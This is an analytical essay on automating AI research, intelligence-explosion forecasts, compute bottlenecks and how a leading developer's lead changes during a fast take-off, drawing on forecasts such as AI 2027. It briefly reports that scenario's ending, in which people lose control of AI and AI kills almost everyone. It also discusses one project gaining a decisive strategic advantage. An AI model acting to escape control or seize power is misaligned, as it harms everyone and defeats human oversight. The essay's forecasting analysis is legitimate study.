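OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published data on how often AI completes real tasks inside their companies. OpenAI released monthly results in September 2026 and extended them in November, and Google released a similar chart for a single period. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these data to calculate that AI fails more than one time in five once a task would take a person longer than about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Extrapolating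 from benchmark scores gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

These results are a serious reason not to treat benchmark scores as a measure of ordinary work. They don't directly contradict METR's findings, because a researcher who hands over dozens of ten-minute tasks a day and discards the failures can still work much faster than before. Neither of the other two leading companies has let an outside group measure its overall pace, as METR did at Anthropic, so nobody can yet tell whether all three are accelerating together. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

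### What 25 AI researchers thought

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI would take over their work. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so in the past. Nine were academics, and the others came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured began in October.

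Most of the group described the same path, in which AI would first help with programming, then handle parts of research projects under human direction, and eventually carry out whole projects alone. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Participants disagreed about how hard the last steps would be. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven participants named compute as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder. Two of them thought it was harder to tell good ideas from bad ones than to produce ideas. Anthropic says its staff still have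 better judgement than AI about which ideas are good.

Researchers at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism after decades of broken promises, and some participants noted that companies have investors to impress. Each group therefore has reasons for its view besides the evidence. The sample can't show how common either view is, because Field and colleagues chose the 182 people they invited partly through personal contacts. Twenty people gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected public release.

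### Forecasts of take-off

In 2023 Tom Davidson, who later worked with Eth on the estimates of software returns, published one of the first detailed models of take-off, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In his model, take-off starts when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it could do all of them. He measured the gap between these points in "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms that use it. His best guess was that training an AI that could do all the tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that could do 20% of them.

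The model then simulated how fast investment, better chips and automated research would supply that increase. Its median estimate was three years, and Davidson put the chance of a take-off shorter than one year at about 25%. These numbers depend heavily on the assumed gap in training requirements. If effective compute grew at a steady rate, a 100-fold gap would take half as long to cross as a 10,000-fold gap. There was little evidence about which gap was right.

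*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, presents its forecast as a story instead of a range. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its best models to speed up its own research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has fewer chips and falls behind, and Chinese agents steal the weights of one of OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, a take-off of about nine months. In one of the two endings, people lose control of AI, which kills almost everyone by 2030.

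The authors have since changed their dates several times. They define an Automated Coder as an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone, is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
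|---|---|---|
| April 2025, in *AI 2027* | AI better than the best programmers | March 2027 |
| About January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 (all the authors of the update) |

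Part of each change came from judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that new models were completing longer programming tasks than expected. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an Automated Coder must succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because a new model had impressed him. By August, the group was looking for methods that did not depend on task length, since nobody knew what length would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

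METR's assessment then surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, depending on the author.

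Their simpler methods put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure, the median is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May makes the date later, because it rules out many of the fastest-growing runs. The forecast deserves less confidence than its precise date suggests, because one or two recent data points move it this much. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

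The original *AI 2027* scenario has a mixed record so far. The pace of research at Anthropic is ahead of the scenario's schedule if METR is right, but Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. He also finds that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicts. *AI 2027* seems to have been more accurate about how useful AI would be to researchers than about how much it could do without them.

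Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. This is a reason to take the companies' expectations more seriously than their commercial interests alone would suggest. It is weaker evidence about take-off, because the predictions were about things like test scores and revenue over a short period, and none covered what happens after AI can do all AI research.

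### Why faster progress is not yet an explosion

An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating because AI is speeding up AI research. METR's public data show a single change, from one fairly steady rate of progress to another about twice as high. The rate could now hold, rise again or fall as ideas get harder to find. Cotra's argument about harder ideas implies that AI would have to multiply researchers' work by a growing factor just to maintain the present pace.

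A trend can also appear to accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold throughout. The total sped up largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of it. For benchmarks, Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can look like faster progress even when ability improves at the same rate.

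Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. METR ruled out only a faster increase in training compute, so both findings can be partly true. If Imas and Garicano are right, some of the speed-up would end when spending stopped growing so quickly.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds strong evidence in METR's work that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He divides the feedback loop behind such an explosion into three links: more capable AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to increase total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce more capable AI.

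He now thinks the first link is much stronger. Early evidence also supports the second, because the pace of progress roughly doubled without any faster growth in compute. This counts against the view of economists who thought a shortage of compute would cancel out almost all the benefit of extra labour. Compute could still limit progress later, especially if many new algorithms work only in larger training runs. He thinks the third link is a little stronger too, because part of the speed-up came from advances becoming easier to make, so the same research effort produced more progress than he had expected. The change is small because AI's extra labour may account for most of the acceleration.

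None of this directly tested whether a software intelligence explosion could happen, because Anthropic's stock of chips kept growing throughout. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it is not confident in the conclusion. Davidson thinks it is still uncertain whether an explosion will happen. Even if the feedback loop is too weak to cause one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

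## Chips, algorithms and money as the price of taking part

Nobody yet knows how far AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips, and the answer affects who can keep competing. A frontier developer needs algorithms, data, staff, compute and the money to pay for them. If one of these is scarce and nothing else can replace it, whoever has the most of it holds an advantage that is hard to overcome through ingenuity alone.

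### Where the compute goes

A developer uses compute in three main ways. Training compute produces the finished model. Experimental compute tests ideas, often on smaller, unreleased models. Inference compute runs a finished model, either to serve customers or to do AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the three separately because a shortage of any one could slow progress even if the others were plentiful.

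Most of the cost of a frontier model goes on finding out how to build it, and the final training run, though the best-known expense, is a fairly small one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and only about a tenth of it on the final runs for models it released. The rest went on experiments, basic research, generating data and other development work. Two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and their final runs took about 12% and 23% of it.

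Compute for AI researchers is the hardest of the three to track. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on its share of research spending, but OpenAI has released one related figure. By late August 2026, its median researcher was using about $600 of coding-agent time a day, up from about $50 in April, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). That is $150,000 over 250 working days. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI earns more than twice that. But the spending has been doubling roughly every month, and after two more doublings it would be well above the salary.

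### Why a million researchers might be short of chips

If a developer gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, the researchers would soon have more ideas than they could test, because the usual way to find out whether a training method works is to train a model with it. Better researchers would waste fewer experiments, but eventually there would be little waste left to cut. Each advance would also need more experiments than the last, as ideas became harder to find, so progress would slow down again. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this argument before disputing it.

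The strength of the argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute and the elasticity is 2, a developer will use about 20% more compute per researcher. If the elasticity is 0.5, it will use only about 5% more, because extra compute is of little use without people to direct it.

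Economists often represent this with a formula in which the elasticity stays constant:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), and the two halves give compute and labour equal weight. With K fixed at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Highest possible pace |
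|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times today's | 250,000 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is above 1, labour can make up for missing compute, though nobody should take a pace of 250,000 times today's literally. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits the pace of research, however many researchers are added. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.7. According to Forethought, Epoch AI used that estimate to argue that a software intelligence explosion would die out early if AI research had a similar elasticity.

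### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They gathered data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, because three of the four companies were founded in 2015 or later. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the price of renting chips and the compute used for research. Compute had become far cheaper relative to researchers, so they could ask how strongly the companies had shifted towards it.

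Their first model counts raw compute. It gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

The paper's second model counts experiments close in size to the developer's largest training runs. Those runs have grown so much that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the theory rules out negative values. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

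If labour can easily replace compute, progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, as before. If it can't, the fixed supply of chips caps total research effort, and an explosion is possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

An elasticity of exactly 1 is less favourable to an explosion than the table suggests, because λ has to be multiplied by labour's share of research effort before it is compared with β. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share is a third, the returns ratio of about 1.4 implied by Chan and colleagues' figures falls below 0.5. Compute could therefore prevent an explosion even if it sets no hard ceiling on the pace of research.

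The choice between the two models depends on whether researchers must test ideas at close to full scale. One statistical check favours the second model. If raw compute were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs should not affect the estimate, but it changes the result completely.

The data suit the first model better. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how research compute changed over time, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction would cancel out if the true fraction were constant. But assuming a constant fraction keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant too, and the second model can't measure anything unless that number changes. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that one third was too low and that the true fraction differs between companies.

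The first estimate is also fragile. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace, which would hardly restrict progress in practice.

### Can better software replace chips?

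Forethought replies that chips matter to research only as a means of running experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then grow during a software explosion, even if nobody installs new chips.

Chan and colleagues object that better algorithms also make the largest training runs more efficient, so if useful experiments must keep up with those runs, a developer can still run only the same number of them. Forethought answers that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it used to, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero but compatible with one somewhat below 1.

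The manufacturing estimates are also weak evidence about AI. In their data, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. A washing-machine factory also has no equivalent of testing an idea on a small AI model first. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, although these may reveal little about what works at much larger scales.

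Forethought adds that a developer needs only one good way around the shortage, such as better tools for existing models or more careful experimental design. But Cunningham and colleagues explain why the easiest improvements may run out. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, further optimization can at most double its speed. Improvements like this take few resources to check, so AI should be good at finding them, but new model designs take more to test.

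Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow an intelligence explosion at first but could stop it later. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Even the low end of the elasticity range matters to rivals, because a ceiling of 32 times today's pace would still allow more than two and a half years of progress in a month, at least until ideas became harder to find.

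Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the whole loop is now, without choosing an elasticity. By their figures, algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, that one-point gain must make research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each one-point gain since coding agents arrived has made research about 9% more productive, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they find it has been getting stronger. The calculation is rough, and the 9% figure comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers.

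Developers could do much to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### What each answer means for competitors

If chips are the bottleneck, the developer with the most compute can run the most experiments, and a rival can't make up the difference by hiring or by automating its staff. The lead would be stable but limited, because the shortage of chips would also hold back the leader's AI researchers. Rivals would compete mainly for chips and electricity.

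If labour can replace compute, better software matters much more. A developer with a third of the leader's chips and software four times as efficient could run more AI researchers than the leader and might pull ahead. A single discovery could change which developer leads, and whoever made it would have good reason to keep it secret.

A smaller developer would still find this difficult. Epoch AI considers whether better algorithms could make up for having a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is a loose precedent, as it may have needed only a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. A shortage of compute can also encourage developers to take more risks, since a failed training run wastes less compute when the run is small.

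But compute-rich developers can test more ideas, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Some inventions, including the transformer, also help them more because their training runs are larger. The modern language model, the discovery of how performance improves with scale, and the first reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes that compute-poor developers probably can't innovate fast enough to close a tenfold gap, but doesn't rule it out.

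Automating AI research would make it even harder for small developers to compete. Today, a small team of exceptional people can come up with better ideas than a much larger company. But automated researchers run on chips, so once AI produces most of the ideas, a developer with more compute can produce and test more of them. A smaller developer would need an insight that the leader's much larger automated workforce had missed.

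### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. It gives the total as a number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Developer | Best estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
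| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The figures include compute for serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's total in 2025. Companies with more compute don't always have better models. Anthropic had about a third less compute than OpenAI but builds models at least as strong, while Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic and isn't among the three companies with the best public models. Roughly a million H100 equivalents seems to have been enough to compete at the frontier in 2025, but didn't guarantee success.

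These estimates also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is more than OpenAI's total supply nine months earlier.

AI developers often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone held about a quarter of the total, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. These figures imply a world total equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which the five developers in the table used around 30%.

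A leader could expand into the other 70%, since a developer with enough money or government backing could take over chips now used for other purposes. SpaceX already rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its rivals in building models.

### What the chips cost and how long they take

In April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were planning to spend $650 billion on capital projects that year, according to Kyle Chan's testimony to a congressional committee on China. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected total for the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. Some of this money pays for future data centres, power contracts and the upkeep of older systems rather than chips for immediate use. Even record spending isn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

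Developers' spending has grown just as steeply. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Revenue has not always covered such costs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic had total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025 and revenue of about $4.5 billion.

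Investors supply the difference, so a developer's access to chips depends partly on what they expect of it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which better models bring in more money, which buys more compute, which produces better models. This loop is slower than the software loop but is clearly operating already, and it favours the developers whose models customers and investors want most. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI cites Anthropic's expansion to argue that lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop frontier compute from growing.

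Time may be a tighter limit, because better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A new data centre also needs a connection to the electricity grid, and Cunningham and colleagues name power as a possible limit on the growth of compute.

Because of these delays, the faster the take-off, the more the outcome depends on who has compute, or can quickly get it, when the take-off starts. In a ten-year take-off, a follower could build new chip plants and data centres and catch up on compute, but in a ten-month one it would have to make do with chips that already exist or are about to leave the factory.

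### American export controls

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Governments can control chips much more easily than algorithms, because chips are physical products from a few suppliers, while algorithms spread through papers, conversations and job changes.

The controls appear to limit how many chips Chinese companies own. China's stock of AI compute in 2026 is projected to be less than 5% of the American stock, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). But the restrictions King describes cover sales, not rentals, so a Chinese developer may still use advanced chips in someone else's data centre. Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent this way. King calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's total by more than 60%. Smuggling adds a further unknown amount.

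Chinese developers also use chips made in China. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes from job advertisements and other evidence that they often run finished models on these chips but rarely use them for the main training of large models. Z.ai trained a 16-billion-parameter image generator entirely on domestic chips, but that model is small by frontier standards.

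The effect of export controls on Chinese AI companies is hard to separate from the effect of a shortage of money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Kyle Chan. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Without export controls, they could buy better chips, but they still couldn't match American spending unless the state or new investors paid for it.

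The shortage has limited Chinese developers' compute more than the quality of their models. If a leader's compute grows fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth as much is about 20 months behind in compute. But in October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. This is only one specialised test, but it suggests that Chinese developers make up for much of their shortfall in compute in other ways.

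Epoch AI expects the gap in overall ability between Chinese developers and the leader to narrow only slightly over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. It finds later years much harder to predict. It also warns that the gap could widen even if China's share of compute stays the same, because developers with more chips can run more AI systems that do research. A Chinese developer that copied the leader's best model would still need chips to run it, so export controls could have a greater effect once AI does most of the research than they do now.

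## What faster progress does to a leader's lead

A developer that is six months behind the leader today could still be six months behind at the end of an intelligence explosion, but much further behind in ability. Even if it cut the delay to a few weeks, the gap in ability could still grow. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves and how much of the improvement the leader keeps to itself. The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts.

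### The same delay at different speeds

Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, one six months after the other, and neither copies anything. The time lead is always six months, but the capability gap is however much a developer improves in that time. If capability grows 3-fold a year, the leader's system is about 1.7 times as capable as the follower's. At 10-fold a year it is about 3.2 times as capable, and at 100-fold a year it is 10 times as capable.

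These gaps stay the same for as long as the growth rate does. If growth accelerates, the gap widens. In the growth equation with an exponent of 2, capability becomes infinite on some finite date (the asymptote), and before then it is inversely proportional to the time remaining. The follower always has six months more to go than the leader:

| Leader's time to the asymptote | Follower's time to the asymptote | Capability gap |
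|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.5 years | 1.25-fold |
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 1.5-fold |
| 6 months | 1 year | 2-fold |
| 0.05 years (18 days) | 0.55 years | 11-fold |

The gap widens only because progress speeds up, so the follower's six-month lag amounts to more progress near the end of the curve than near the beginning. The follower is still as good at research as it was, and the leader has done nothing to hold it back.

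The leader's advantage also grows on the path that Chan and colleagues calculate for fully automated research. If a rival followed that path six months behind the leader, the leader's software would be about 2.5 times as efficient as the rival's at the start, and nearly 40 times as efficient once the pace of progress had risen tenfold. Because the gap widens in this way, Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

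The leader's lead can stop widening once rounds of improvement reach a minimum length. In Solomonoff's example, computing speed doubles every three months once the doublings can't get any shorter. A rival six months behind is then always two doublings behind, so the leader stays four times as fast. If each round instead brought a bigger proportional gain than the last, the gap would keep widening even though the rounds were no longer getting shorter.

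The size at which the gap settles depends on the length of the shortest loop. If that loop took one week instead of three months, the same rival would be 26 doublings behind, a gap of about 67 million-fold, unless some other limit stopped progress first. The gap would shrink as the leader approached such a limit, because the follower would keep improving after the leader had levelled off. But Ord notes that an explosion might stall well below the limits of intelligence itself, so two developers might not end up at the same level.

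The size of the gap in ability also depends on how people measure it, while the time lead does not. If one system makes a mistake on 1% of tasks and another on 0.1%, the better system can be described as making a tenth as many mistakes or as being 0.9 percentage points more accurate. Epoch AI reports both the time lead and the ability gap for open-weight models in 2026. On average, they were four months and 8 points behind the best closed models on its index, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

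### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

In practice, developers copy one another, and many people expect this to keep a gradual take-off competitive. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could still pull far enough ahead to take over the world. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, and still put the chance of a single project or AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

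Kokotajlo concluded from history that a 30-year technological lead would have been decisive at several points since the Industrial Revolution. If change is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He thought gaps of about a year were normal between technology projects, so the question was whether a leader could keep a lead that long.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue that a leader's advantage can grow even if the rest of the world produces far more ideas in total. The usual objection was that the leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project publishes or hoards the ideas it discovers, and it can use its own hoarded ideas and all public ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 100 more and its nearest rival has hoarded 10. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and the rival 1,010. If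 projects discover new ideas in proportion to the ideas they can use, the leader makes about 9% more discoveries than its rival, so its advantage in ideas grows as long as both keep hoarding.

A project that hoards its innovations instead of selling them earns less money. Kokotajlo thought a leader could cover the lost income for about five years with money from investors, a parent company or a government. His example was DeepMind, which had never made a profit then and was losing about a billion dollars a year. That example is weaker now that frontier developers need tens of billions of dollars for compute.

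### The error he found

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), published in January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Critics had often attacked the claim that a leader could maintain its lead, but as far as he could tell, none of them had noticed this mistake.

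Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 50 ideas a year, so the leader is two years ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 500 ideas a year and can close the 100-idea gap in about ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the follower lacks.

Kokotajlo's review explains the difference between a time lead and a capability gap with two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The cars represent two developers that share nothing, the distance between them represents the capability gap, and the three seconds represent the time lead.

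Public research speeds up both developers at once, like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. Suppose this wind provides 90% of the lead car's acceleration. It makes the second car faster without adding to the distance between the cars, so the second car needs less time to cover that distance. The distance still grows slightly because the cars' own engines provide a little of the acceleration, but the time between the cars shrinks greatly.

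Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader makes only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual take-off would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He told a commenter that the core argument now supported nearly the opposite of his original conclusion. He still thought a decisive lead was possible, but that it would need stronger causes than hoarding a few ideas.

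### How much of the progress is private

The wind can be put into numbers. Suppose the leader gains one unit of capability a month and is six units ahead, which is six months at that pace. Progress then becomes ten times as fast for both developers. Some of the leader's new progress is private, and the follower has to repeat that work itself, six months later. The rest reaches both developers immediately. After at least six months at the new pace, the lead looks like this:

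| Private share of the leader's progress | Capability gap | Time lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 units | 6 months |
| 50% | 33 units | 3.3 months |
| 30% | 22 units | 2.2 months |
| 10% | 11 units | 5 weeks |
| 0% | 6 units | 18 days |

The private share of the original gap grows tenfold, because the follower is still six months behind on it. The remaining share stays the same size, but the follower can now cover it ten times as fast. In the rows between the extremes, the gap grows while the time lead shrinks.

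In his review, Kokotajlo suggested that 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for this figure. In the table, a 30% share makes the gap almost four times as large but cuts the time lead by nearly two thirds, so that share would be decisive only if the leader could do something important in about two months.

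Copying also takes time, which the table ignores. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an equation that allows for the delay:

dG/dt = ν − a − δG

G is the capability gap, ν (nu) is the leader's speed, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. The follower gains more by copying when the gap is wider, so if ν is greater than a, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ, where copying exactly offsets the follower's slower research.

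Suppose the leader gains 1 unit a month, while the follower gains 0.2 from its own research and closes 10% of the gap each month by copying. The gap settles at 8 units, because the follower then gains 0.8 units a month from copying and 0.2 from its own research, which matches the leader's pace. The follower stays eight months behind.

If research becomes ten times as fast at both developers while copying still closes 10% of the gap a month, the gap settles at 80 units and the time lead stays at eight months. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the gap stays at 8 units and the time lead falls to about 24 days. Both the gap and the time lead therefore differ by a factor of ten depending on whether copying keeps up with research, which is disputed. A short take-off might end before the gap settled, because with copying at 10% a month the gap takes about seven months to get halfway to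 its new level.

Gan also has a fuller version in which better AI speeds up research at both developers. It covers an 18-month take-off, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts six months behind and closes about 10.6% of the gap in ability each month by copying. Solving the equations month by month gives a gap that still grows, from about 6% of the whole range to about 64% by the time the leader finishes, even though the time since the leader was at the follower's level falls from six months to just under five.

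If the leader stopped at the start of this take-off, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six, because there would be less left to copy as it got closer. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Together they imply that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from copying, but nobody has measured that share. In a simpler version of the model, the share is 94% if the delay is four months and 58% if it is eight.

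### Who can use the leader's AI

Better AI alone widens a leader's capability gap without lengthening its time lead. In the example of the two cars, the lead car is always faster, but the car behind reaches the same speed when it gets to the same place. Likewise, a follower that reaches the leader's present level will have equally good AI to help with its research. The dominance doctrine, which holds that a leader with better AI improves faster and so pulls away, leaves this out.

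The time lead grows only if the leader has an advantage that the follower will still lack when it reaches the same level of ability, such as more chips or a shorter research cycle. Suppose two developers start at the same level, but one takes 50% longer to complete each stage of the take-off. If the leader takes six years, the follower finishes three years later. If the leader takes six months, the follower finishes three months later. The same advantage adds less to the time lead in a faster take-off because it has less time to build up.

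Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States has an advantage over China in compute that will compound as AI takes over more of the research. In the paper's favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. That scenario also assumes that governments stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese developers' use of foreign data centres and disrupt distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these measures, and the paper doesn't model how large the lead would be. But it does identify a lasting difference between the competitors, their access to compute, which the simple version of the dominance doctrine leaves out.

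More compute helps the leader only to the extent that rivals don't have it too. If chip supplies grow everywhere at once, every developer speeds up. Gan calculates that if a leader stopped when it was six months ahead, a follower with as much compute could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything, because it would have more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress. Faster progress therefore shortens time leads when it comes from more chips across the industry, but not necessarily when it comes from a leader's private software.

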